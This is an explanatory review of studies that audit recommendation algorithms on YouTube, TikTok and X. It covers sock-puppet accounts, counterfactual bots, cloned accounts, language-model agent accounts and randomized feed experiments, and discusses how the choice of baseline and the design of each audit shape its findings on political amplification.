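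The researchers read these results as signs of a right-wing bias in YouTube's algorithm. Because the audit did not compare recommendations with the supply of videos, the results could also mean that right-wing political videos were more numerous or more popular on YouTube.

For the second test, each sock puppet started from a randomly chosen training video and followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 videos. Among the very-right accounts, the share of very-right videos peaked at 1.7 times its starting level after one step and had fallen to about 1.37 times that level after 20. Haroon and colleagues report the final figure as a 37% increase over the trail. The very-left accounts showed no lasting increase in very-left videos.

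The videos became only slightly more extreme. The average slant of very-right videos watched by very-right accounts went from 0.77 to 0.79, and the corresponding figure on the left went from −0.75 to −0.79. But this measure had little room to change, because it averaged only videos already classed as very right or very left, whose slants all have absolute values between 0.6 and 1. It could have stayed almost unchanged even if recommendations had led from mainstream partisan news to far more radical videos.

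A separate measure used lists of channels that earlier researchers had classified as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. The share of recommendations leading to these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. At least one such recommendation appeared for 36.1% of the sock puppets, with 40% for the very-right accounts and 32% for the left and centre ones. These shares are higher because small chances add up over a long trail. For example, a 2% chance at each of 20 steps gives a 33% chance of at least one such recommendation.

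These numbers depend on the lists, which include socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon and white-identity ones. The lists also cover fewer of the obscure channels that appeared later in the trails. Of the channels at the first step, 37.9% were in the source lists, problematic or not, compared with 21.6% at the twentieth. The researchers therefore think they undercounted problematic recommendations towards the end.

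### How fast TikTok responds to an interest

Haroon and colleagues fixed each account's history before measuring anything. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, instead recorded the feed as the history built up. Their bots began as new users interested in gaming, food, or both. They used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to check from each video's description and hashtags whether it matched the bot's interests. If it did, the bot watched the video again, liked it and followed its creator.

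The researchers then used a statistical test for sudden changes to find the point where matching videos became more common. They report 12 runs in each condition, though one chart in the preprint refers to 14.

| Bot's interest | Average videos watched before the rise | Matching share of all videos in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67.4% |
| Food | 140 | 52.3% |
| Both | 93 | 67.2% |

In most runs the rise began within the first 200 videos, a result also reported in the version published in *EPJ Data Science* (2026). Around that point, the share of gaming videos rose by about 0.9 percentage points with each video watched, and the share of food videos by about 0.5. TikTok kept mixing in other subjects. The chance that the next video was about gaming was 68.4% after a gaming video and 67% after an unrelated one, so the feed did not run in long unbroken streaks. For bots with both interests,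 about 49% of videos were about gaming and 18% about food. The variety of hashtags fell as matching videos increased.

The researchers measured amplification against two baselines. One was the share of matching videos in the same run before the rise. The other was the share of, for example, gaming videos in the feeds of bots interested only in food.

The baselines can give very different ratios. Suppose gaming videos make up 10% of a new account's feed. A food bot starts from the same 10%, but gaming may fall to 5% once food takes up half its feed. A gaming bot whose feed is 67.4% gaming would then have an amplification of 574% against its own early feed and 1,248% against the food bot's. The larger figure partly reflects food crowding gaming out of the comparison feed. But if TikTok starts responding to likes before the test detects a change, the early-feed baseline will be too high and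 the ratio too low.

The second baseline is too low for bots with both interests, because Baumann and colleagues averaged the gaming and food baselines even though these bots counted a video as matching if it was about either subject. If other bots' feeds contain 5% gaming and 5% food, close to 10% of their videos would match, but the averaged baseline would be 5%. This makes amplification look about twice as large as it should. Matching videos filled about two-thirds of these bots' feeds, so a corrected baseline would still leave a large increase unless gaming and food were already very common on TikTok.

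### Out-of-network posts on X before the 2024 election

Early audits of Twitter usually used fewer than ten accounts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* summarises one from 2021, in which Bandy and Diakopoulos had accounts follow the same users as typical members of different communities. They found that the ranked feed increased exposure to niche partisan accounts and reduced exposure to bipartisan sources.

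In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 accounts on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024 and collected 9.79 million posts. They concentrated on out-of-network posts, so they compared partisan accounts with politically balanced ones instead of using a chronological baseline.

Each of the four groups had 30 accounts. The left-leaning accounts followed ten left-of-centre news outlets, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz, and the Democrats' official House and Senate accounts. The right-leaning accounts followed the equivalent outlets, candidates and party accounts on the right. The balanced accounts followed moderate outlets from both sides and both parties' candidates, and the neutral accounts followed nobody. None of the accounts liked, replied to or clicked on anything, so their follows were the main signal of their politics. A program collected each account's For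 You feed four times a day.

Ye and colleagues gave more weight to posts near the top of a feed, assuming that the top fifth of posts receives 70% of attention. An author's exposure, E, is the weighted number of their posts per 1,000 in the feed. For the left-leaning accounts, the author's amplification is:

amplification = ((E for left-leaning accounts + 1) ÷ (E for balanced accounts + 1) − 1) × 100%

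Adding 1 made little difference in Twitter's study, where the audiences were large, but here the exposures are small, so it pulls every result towards zero. With these weights, the average post counts for about 0.17. Suppose an author wrote ten of every 1,000 posts shown to left-leaning accounts and five of every 1,000 shown to balanced ones, spread evenly through the feed. The exposures would be about 1.7 and 0.8, and the formula would give an amplification of about 45%, although the author's exposure was twice as high among left-leaning accounts.

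The study found that partisan accounts saw more content from their own side. Among the 50 authors X recommended most, those who got more exposure than in the balanced feeds gained an average of 37% in the left-leaning accounts' feeds and 30% in the right-leaning accounts' feeds. The study's formula understates these increases. Elon Musk and the conservative activists Charlie Kirk and Jack Posobiec lost the most exposure in the left-leaning accounts' feeds.

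The neutral accounts came closest to showing what X recommended to a new user. Among the 20 authors most recommended to these accounts, right-leaning authors accounted for 30% of the exposure and left-leaning authors for 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%. As with YouTube, the audit cannot show whether X favoured right-leaning authors or those authors were just more active and popular there at the time.

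Ye and colleagues also measured how unequally X divided exposure among the authors it recommended. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every author gets the same exposure and approaches 1 if a single author gets all of it. The average was above 0.45. Inequality was highest for the right-leaning accounts and lowest for the neutral ones, so X divided exposure more evenly for a new user with no follows than for a user who followed one party.

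### Accounts run by language models

Accounts that never react give a platform little to learn from, and scripts that like every matching post are predictable. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead let a language model decide how each account would behave. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on US election day.

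The accounts represented 14 personas, or fictional users, with 80 accounts for each. The researchers drew each persona's age, gender, race, education and city from US census data, and its politics from the Pew Research Center's classification of American voters. GPT-4o received the persona's description with each post and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The instructions pushed GPT-4o to choose one of the first three at least once every five posts. Before the experiment, it had also chosen which accounts to follow from X's page of suggestions.

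Every account browsed the For You feed and the chronological Following feed four times a day each, for about ten minutes each time. Each account therefore had its own baseline, as each volunteer did in the browser-extension studies. In total, the accounts saw over 200,000 posts.

To calculate amplification for a type of post, such as toxic posts, the researchers measured its share of each feed for each account on each day. They averaged these daily shares within each account, then across accounts, and then calculated the ratio between the two feeds. This order matters because X temporarily locked some accounts, leaving them with fewer days of data. Suppose toxic posts make up 10% of the For You feed of an account with 20 days of data, and 30% for one with two days. Averaging all 22 days together gives about 12%, close to the first account's share, whereas averaging within accounts first weights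 the accounts equally and gives 20%.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
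| By authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

Toxic posts had the highest ratio overall, but they were rare, so a 39.2% increase raised their share of the feed by only about 1.5 percentage points. The 14.2% increase in political posts raised their share by over five points. The rise in toxic posts is consistent with the February 2023 recordings of volunteers' feeds.

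The For You feed increased right-leaning posts by about the same proportion for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. If X had only been matching posts to each user's politics, right-leaning posts should have increased much less for left-leaning accounts. Left-leaning posts did not measurably increase even for left-leaning accounts, and they fell by 17% for right-leaning ones. The feed amplified toxic posts only for left-leaning accounts, possibly because it showed them more hostile right-leaning posts, but the study did not test this.

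As in Twitter's study, the ratio leaves out any effect of the platform's account suggestions. The Following feed contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, and its accounts came from X's suggestions and from authors the agents followed while browsing.

The 80 accounts for one persona also all follow the same instructions, so for comparisons between left and right they are closer to one person observed 80 times than to 80 people. Morosini and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole personas when calculating confidence intervals, but 14 personas are still a small sample of political behaviour.

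The duplicates were more useful for testing whether X responds to the location, age or gender a profile suggests. Within each persona, 20 accounts kept the original profile, 20 appeared to be in another place, 20 gave a different age, and 20 had a name suggesting a different gender. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same, so any systematic difference between these groups should come from X's response to the profile. Averaged over all personas, none of the three changes had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 estimated effects were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 13. Further tests also indicated that the same change increased a type of post for some personas and reduced it for others. The researchers call this part of the study exploratory because 20 accounts per group are too few to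 establish any one of those effects.

The two audits of X seem to disagree about whether it amplifies left-leaning content for left-leaning accounts. Ye and colleagues found that these accounts saw more of left-leaning authors, while Morosini and colleagues found no amplification of left-leaning posts for them. The audits differed in many ways, including how the accounts behaved, but the different baselines alone could produce this disagreement. Suppose left-leaning posts make up 12% of a left-leaning account's For You feed, 12% of its Following feed, and 8% of a balanced account's For You feed. Amplification is then 0% relative to the account's own Following feed and 50% relative to the balanced account's For You feed.

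## What sock puppets can and cannot show

A sock-puppet audit measures how a platform responds to behaviour that researchers chose. It doesn't measure how common that behaviour is, so an average over its accounts does not describe what the public sees. Suppose far-right videos make up 50% of recommendations to viewers with a far-right history and 2% of those to everyone else. In an audit with five equal groups of accounts, one of them far right, the average would be 11.6%. But in the panel of US viewers described below, only about 1.1% of viewing histories consisted mostly of far-right content. Weighting the far-right group at 1.1% would lower the average to 2.5%.

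An audit can still establish that a platform does something at all. If TikTok shows gambling videos to an account with a stated age of 13, that is a failure even if few children behave like the account.

A sock puppet's results depend on its rule for clicking as well as its viewing history. Haroon and colleagues' accounts followed YouTube's suggestions for 20 videos in a row, which few people would do. Earlier research was often cruder. *Systematic review*, which surveyed studies of YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, found that most ignored personalisation. Many estimated the chance of reaching such content by following links at random from a starting video.

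### Bots that copy real viewers

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues based their accounts' behaviour on that of real people in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024). Nielsen, a measurement company, had recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. From this data, the researchers extracted 24,871 histories of 120 consecutive YouTube videos and selected 125 of them, 32 from viewers of centrist content and 93 from light, medium or heavy viewers of far-right content.

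For each history, four bots signed in to separate Google accounts and watched the same first 60 videos in the same order. One bot, the control, then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three each followed a fixed rule for 60 videos. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked at random from the first 30 sidebar suggestions, and one picked at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage. The researchers ran each history 2.6 times on average to allow for random variation.

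Every video received its channel's partisan score, which is negative on the left and positive on the right. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, and the researchers counted anything above about 0.16 as far right. They then calculated:

gap = average score of the control's videos − average score of the rule-following bot's videos

Suppose a viewer called Ray watches 60 videos with an average score of 0.14, then 60 more with an average of 0.15. After the same first 60, the bot that takes the top suggestion averages 0.06. Ray's choices were 0.09 further right than the bot's, so he would have watched less partisan videos if he had accepted YouTube's suggestions. An ordinary audit could still report that YouTube recommends right-leaning videos to right-wing viewers, because the bot's videos also lean right.

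Real histories showed the same pattern. For centrist viewers, all four bots watched similar content. For far-right viewers, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the control, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers. In a regression, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003. Forty such videos would add about 0.08 to 0.12, or one to one and a half standard deviations. The gap hardly changed over the 60 steps, so there was no sign of gradual drift towards extremes. An additional experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

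Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly YouTube responds when someone loses interest in far-right videos. Their bots followed a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. Lengthening the far-right history from 30 videos to 120 slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

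These results are compatible with those of Haroon and colleagues, whose very-right accounts received a very-right video as their first recommendation 65.5% of the time. If people with such histories would otherwise choose very-right videos 80% of the time, following the first recommendation would make their viewing more moderate. The baselines differ because Haroon and colleagues compared accounts with different histories, while the counterfactual-bot study compared recommendations with what the same person went on to watch.

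The researchers call the gap the user's "preference", but the control's history may include clicks on recommendations. Suppose Ray found 20 of his later videos in the sidebar by picking the most partisan of 30 suggestions each time. A bot that picks at random will usually choose one of the other 29. The method would then attribute those 20 videos to Ray's preference, although he might never have found them without the sidebar. Earlier recommendations may also have helped shape his tastes. The study is therefore good evidence that YouTube did not push passive desktop viewers towards extremes in early 2023, but much weaker evidence about whether recommendations help committed viewers find more of what they want.

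The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube might respond differently to viewing at a normal pace. Scoring by channel hides any move from a channel's mild videos to its extreme ones. Because YouTube changed its recommendations substantially in 2019, the experiment cannot test claims about earlier years.

### The amplification paradox

Audits that follow recommendations blindly tend to find a drift towards extreme videos. Studies of real browsing records find that people mostly reach such videos in other ways, including from other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) is named after this conflict and presents a simulation in which both findings are true.

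The simulation has 600 users, ordered from left to right, and 600 videos: 200 centrist, 125 left, 125 right, 75 far left and 75 far right. Each video has a utility for each user, which is how much that user wants to watch it. Far-left and far-right videos have high utility for only a few users.

The recommender finds the ten users whose histories are most like the viewer's and scores each video the viewer has not yet seen:

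score = (summed similarity of those who watched the video) ÷ (summed similarity of all ten)

If there were only three such users, with similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, a video watched by the first two would score 1.4 ÷ 2.0, or 0.7. The viewer gets 20 recommendations at a time and picks one. The researchers first let all the users pick according to their utilities, which gave the recommender a record to learn from. They then tested it on new users.

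When new users picked videos at random, as a blind audit does, they saw more and more far-left and far-right videos wherever they started. For those who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users picked videos in proportion to utility, what they watched no longer drifted toward the extremes. Users never chose extreme videos more often than they would have from the whole catalogue without a recommender. Compared with that baseline, the recommender reduced the consumption of extreme videos.

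Suppose three of a centrist's 20 recommendations are far-right videos, and she values each of those a tenth as much as any other video. A random picker would choose a far-right video 15% of the time, but she would choose one only 1.7% of the time (0.3 ÷ 17.3). Because she rarely watches them, the recommender has little reason to offer her more.

A recommender can also reduce far-right viewing by someone who likes far-right videos. Suppose a user gives far-right videos a utility of 5, right-wing videos 3 and everything else 0. Choosing from the whole catalogue, he would watch far-right videos half the time, because its 75 far-right videos and its 125 right-wing videos each have a total utility of 375. If the recommender offers him four far-right and 16 right-wing videos, he picks a far-right one 20 ÷ 68, or 29%, of the time. Far-right videos make up 20% of his recommendations and 12.5% of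 the catalogue, so an audit would report amplification of 60%, even though he watches 41% fewer of them than he would if he chose from the whole catalogue.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an "existence proof". It shows that one plausible set of assumptions produces both findings, but not that YouTube works this way, and they did not test other settings. The result also does not depend on the videos being political, since videos about Japanese carpentry would behave the same way if they appealed to equally few people. A more serious limit is that the users' tastes never change. People who worry about radicalisation fear that watching extreme videos makes viewers want more of them, and the model excludes that possibility.

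Experiments with people can replace a sock puppet's assumed choices with real ones. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose among four YouTube videos. For some, three of the four were on the same political side as the last video they had watched, while for others the sides were balanced. Participants chose up to five videos in one session, so the experiment does not test months of viewing.

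### Testing audits where the answer is known

An outsider cannot check an audit of a real platform against the truth. *Auditing the audits* avoids this problem by using the simulated Twitter described earlier. Because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti built both a ranked and a chronological feed for every account, they could calculate the difference between them for realistic users. They then calculated what an audit would find if its accounts followed fewer people or read fewer tweets.

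One measure was the median age of the tweets in each feed:

| Simulated accounts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic number of followed accounts | 0.8 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 10 to 100 followed accounts | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Sessions of 10 tweets | 0.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Sessions of 50 tweets | 1.1 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours |

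Accounts that followed 10 to 100 others showed only about half the realistic difference between the feeds. When an account follows few others, there are fewer tweets to choose from, so ranking can change the feed less. One sentence in the paper states that such an audit may overestimate the difference, but the paper's figures and discussion show the opposite. Three-quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 accounts, and a third followed over 1,000, but each sock puppet in an earlier audit of Twitter followed fewer than 60.

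Short sessions can exaggerate the difference between two feeds. If the feeds order the same 200 tweets differently, their first ten may have little in common, but anyone who reads all 200 will see the same set. In the simulation, the variety of authors in the first ten tweets was 40.0% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, compared with 29.8% lower in sessions of realistic length. Recordings of volunteers' feeds can have the same problem, since they often cover only the top of the feed.

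An audit that follows too few accounts and reads too few tweets could come close to the right answer because the two errors offset each other. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti show the likely direction of these errors on a similar platform, but auditors can't use the figures to correct a real audit. The errors could be a different size on X because the simulated feeds contained no out-of-network tweets and the simulated software did not learn from what users did during the 15 days.

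### Design choices and contradictory findings

Audits of YouTube have reached opposite conclusions about the political bias of its recommendations. Haroon and colleagues reported signs of a right-wing bias. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues used 360 bots and concluded that the algorithm leans left (*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, 2023).

*How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) tested whether differences in method could explain such contradictions. Each account watched 32 training videos, opened a "seed" video and then followed recommendations for ten steps. The researchers changed one design choice at a time and ran both versions simultaneously. They looked for differences larger than those between identical set-ups, as other audits do with twin accounts.

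| Design choice | Effect on the average views of recommended videos |
|---|---|
| Fringe or mainstream seed video | 1.5 to 2.9 million |
| Fringe or mainstream training videos | 0.8 to 1.8 million |
| First or tenth step | 5.9 million |
| Signed in, or recognised only by cookies | None detected |
| Watching 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of each training video | None detected |
| Clicking on a video or loading its address | None detected |

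On average, the single seed video influenced YouTube's recommendations more than the 32 training videos before it, so they depended heavily on what the account had just watched. The number of steps had the largest effect. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth. Each list of recommendations also became less varied, falling from the equivalent of about 24 equally common channels to about nine. An auditor who stopped after one step could conclude that YouTube favours popular and varied videos, but after ten steps the same auditor could conclude that it narrows what people see.

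Chandio and colleagues suggest that similar choices may explain the dispute over YouTube's politics, since the two audits differed in how they kept track of accounts, how much of each video they watched and which seed videos they used. Of these three differences, only the choice of seed videos had a detectable effect in their own tests, and they did not repeat either audit or measure political slant. They have shown that design can change a conclusion about popularity or variety. Nobody has demonstrated that it reversed one about politics, though it may well have.

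Finding no effect in those tests also does not show that a choice is harmless. Each version of the tests had only four sets of recommendations. For watching 50% or 25% of each video, the confidence interval ran from −3.5 to +1.5 million views, so the test could have missed an effect as large as that of some training videos. The tests also used only mainstream videos. The evidence on signing in conflicts. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in trial runs that signed-out bots got recommendations that related differently to their viewing history, so they used real accounts.

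### Cloned accounts

Two accounts trained by the same script soon have different histories, because the platform shows them different posts. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) solved this problem on TikTok by cloning accounts. They recorded the messages the TikTok app sent to the company's servers while one account watched and skipped videos. They then altered the messages to appear to come from a new account and sent them again. TikTok's software treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos.

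To check the method, the researchers trained an account on cooking videos and cloned it four times. They then requested the next 200 videos for every account without playing them. The clones' feeds contained about as many cooking videos as the original's, and far more than the feeds of three accounts with no history.

Kaplan and colleagues used clones to test TikTok's controls for seeing less of a topic. They made six copies of an account with an interest in cooking. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped everything, and two used the "Not Interested" button after watching each cooking video. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. Because all six began with the same history, only their later behaviour and chance can explain the differences. In ten of 15 further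 runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did.

Kaplan and colleagues also had some accounts start watching the topic again after skipping 200 videos in a row. In 11 of 15 runs, these accounts then got significantly more videos on the topic than accounts that kept skipping. The researchers call this a relapse. But the comparison does not show that the earlier viewing still affected TikTok's recommendations, because a new account that started watching the topic might have got just as many.

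Cloning removes the differences between accounts' histories, but the behaviour is still artificial. Kaplan and colleagues say they were not trying to reproduce how people act, and hardly anyone skips 200 videos in a row or presses a button on every cooking video. Their results show that the button can work, but don't measure how often people manage to get rid of a topic. Clones also copy only an account's feed activity, not its searches. The method relies on interfaces that TikTok does not document and could change at any time.

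Cloning could start from a volunteer's donated history instead of a scripted one. Researchers could then test different actions on several copies of a real person's account, much as the counterfactual bots did on YouTube, but without having to watch every video again. Researchers would still invent the actions taken after cloning.

### Language-model agents

Agents such as those Morosini and colleagues ran on X are less predictable than scripts, and they let researchers vary a user's apparent identity separately from the user's behavior. A real 25-year-old and a real 55-year-old differ in both, so either could explain a difference between their feeds. Researchers can remove that ambiguity by changing only the age on an agent's profile.

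The remaining weakness is that nobody knows whether people who fit a persona's description would act as the model does. For example, the agents had to react to at least one post in five, so they gave X's software far more to learn from than most people do. The time they spent on each post was also misleading because it depended on the model's processing time, not on interest.

Morosini and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's biases cancel out when they compare accounts with the same persona. That works for their tests of age, gender and location, where both groups have the same biases, but not for amplification. If GPT-4o likes more angry posts than the people it imitates would, the For You feed will contain more of them, and the amplification ratio for anger will rise. Researchers could test for this by giving the model posts that volunteers had seen and comparing its reactions with theirs.

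### What an audit should report

Chandio and colleagues recommend that auditors describe their set-up in detail and limit their conclusions to it. For YouTube, that means listing the training and seed videos, the rule for choosing the next video and the number of steps. For a feed of posts, it means giving the number of followed accounts and the number of posts read in each session. An auditor who does not know the right session length can report results for several lengths. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti published the distribution of session lengths they recorded from volunteers on desktop computers, in which about three-quarters of sessions were longer than 15 tweets.

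Readers also need to know how much results differed between identical accounts, how many accounts the researchers excluded because training failed or the platform locked them, and what shares they used to calculate each amplification ratio.

Showing political bias requires testing other explanations. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found that TikTok's recommendations leaned Republican. It then modelled which videos TikTok would have recommended if it had relied only on visible signs of popularity, such as views, likes, comments and followers. For example, if popularity alone predicted a Republican lead of five percentage points and the sock puppets saw a lead of 12, popularity would not explain the other seven points. The test is demanding because the popularity figures already include the effect of any past promotion by TikTok.

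Auditors should use a panel or donated data to estimate how common the behaviour their sock puppets imitate is among real users. Suppose sock puppets that watch 100 gambling videos in two days then get feeds that are 40% gambling. If one adult user in 200 watches that much, a platform with 20 million adult users would have about 100,000 people whose feeds might look like that. Without this estimate, a regulator can still ask the platform to change how it treats such accounts, but cannot tell whether the change would affect 100 people or 100,000.

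## Experiments that assign people to a feed

Sock-puppet audits use automated accounts, so they cannot show whether a feed changes people's opinions. Recordings of volunteers' feeds cannot show this either, because the volunteers chose their feed before the study began. On X, people who choose the chronological feed are more likely to have a degree and are slightly older than those who keep the ranked one. Any political differences between the two groups may therefore have nothing to do with the feeds.

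Researchers can isolate a feed's effect by randomly assigning real users to different feeds. The groups are alike on average at the start, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the feed. Researchers can also measure what people in these groups saw, how long they stayed and what they came to think. Twitter's 2021 study used random assignment but recorded only reach, so it could not test whether the additional exposure affected opinions.

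### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, and 16 other academics worked with Meta to test a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram from 24 September to 23 December 2020. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The researchers randomly assigned some of them to the chronological feed, while the control group kept the ordinary ranked one.

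Meta recruited participants with invitations at the top of their feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that in another experiment from the same project, only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part. That experiment's control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user in the US. Guess and colleagues weighted their results by characteristics such as activity and predicted ideology, which corrects for measured differences but not for willingness to join a study.

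The share of content from untrustworthy sources was over two-thirds higher in Facebook's chronological feed than in its ranked one. The share of political content was about 15% higher, and the share of uncivil content was almost 50% lower. Measured against the chronological feed, ranking therefore reduced the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 41% and political content by 13%, and nearly doubled the share of uncivil content. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* attributes the reduction in untrustworthy content to Meta's software, which lowered the ranking of sources that repeatedly shared misinformation.

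The increase in untrustworthy content was small in absolute terms. Untrustworthy sources supplied only 2.6% of the average Facebook feed, according to *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, from UT Austin's Moody College of Communication, so an increase of two-thirds adds fewer than two posts per hundred. People on the chronological feed also spent substantially less time on both platforms, so they may not have seen more untrustworthy posts in total. If someone went from 100 posts a day to 55, the number of untrustworthy posts would fall from 2.6 to 2.4, despite their larger share. People spent some of that time on other platforms instead. Iyer gives increases of 36% for TikTok and 20% for YouTube, so the experiment partly replaced one ranked feed with another.

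Guess and colleagues predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarisation, political knowledge and participation. Their surveys showed no statistically significant change in any of these, including affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party and its supporters), polarisation over issues and self-reported turnout.

Two companion experiments on Facebook also did not change polarisation. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds. The other, by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Removing reshared posts did reduce participants' knowledge of the news, so surveys of this kind can detect effects.

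Guess and colleagues suggested that three months might be too short to change such attitudes. Participants on the chronological feed also saw posts by friends who still had ranked feeds, the same interference that affected Twitter's study. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, says in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that social media's role in increasing polarisation is "potentially overstated", but that the results do not rule out a past role.

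Meta could reject the academics' designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Facebook's ranked feed changed while the experiment was running. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to reduce the visibility of news from untrustworthy sources. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the feed used as the comparison. Without this information, readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people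 from misinformation.

Bagchi and colleagues used another Meta dataset, which records views of links to news articles. They found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period from election day, 3 November 2020, to March 2021. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues replied that this caveat does not cover a control condition that changed partway through the experiment.

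A rough correction for the emergency measures, using the two sets of figures, makes the result smaller but does not reverse it. If the measures caused the whole 24% fall and applied on 51 of the experiment's 91 days, they lowered the ranked feed's average share of untrustworthy content by about 13%. Without them, ranking would have reduced that share by about 32% relative to the chronological feed, instead of 41%. Even if the measures had applied on all 91 days, the corrected reduction would be 22%.

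The correction is uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with at least two reports for misinformation, while Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets. A surge of false claims after the election could also have hidden part of the measures' effect, so the true fall may have been larger than 24%.

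The random comparison is still valid for that autumn. The dispute is over how far its findings, including those on attitudes, apply to other months. The everyday ranked feed was probably closer to the chronological feed in untrustworthy content than the emergency version was, so any effect of that content on attitudes would have been even harder to detect in a comparison using the everyday feed. But the emergency measures may also have changed how much uncivil or partisan content people saw. Outsiders cannot check this because Meta has not published the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes.

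### Switching the ranked feed on and off on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) reports an experiment run without X's help. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could pay people to use the feed assigned to them. The survey company YouGov recruited active US users that July, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey after an average of seven weeks.

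At the start, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers assigned everyone to one of the two feeds with equal probability, regardless of which they had used before. This produced two experiments, one that switched some of the 1,206 chronological-feed users to the ranked feed and one that switched some of the 3,759 ranked-feed users to the chronological feed. In both, the other participants kept the feed they had. The Meta experiment had tested only the switch from ranked to chronological.

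Outside researchers cannot force participants to use the feed they are assigned. In the final survey, 85% of participants said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time. Compliance was 89% among those who ran the researchers' browser extension, which showed which feed they were using. Gauthier and colleagues compared people by the feed assigned to them, not the one they used. This preserves the random assignment but understates the effect on people who complied. If a feed changes an opinion by ten percentage points and 15% of each group use the other group's feed throughout, the measured difference will be seven points.

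The extension also recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's two feeds, and a language model labelled them.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +19.9% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3.1% |
| By political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +27.4% |
| By news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | −58.1% |
| By entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +21.5% |

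The last column compares each participant's own two feeds, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the averages. X's ranking promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones, but its largest effect was to cut posts from news outlets by more than half.

The next table gives the effects on participants in standard deviations (SD). "Switched on" means moving from the chronological feed to the ranked one.

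| Outcome | Switched on | 95% confidence interval | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 | +0.01 |
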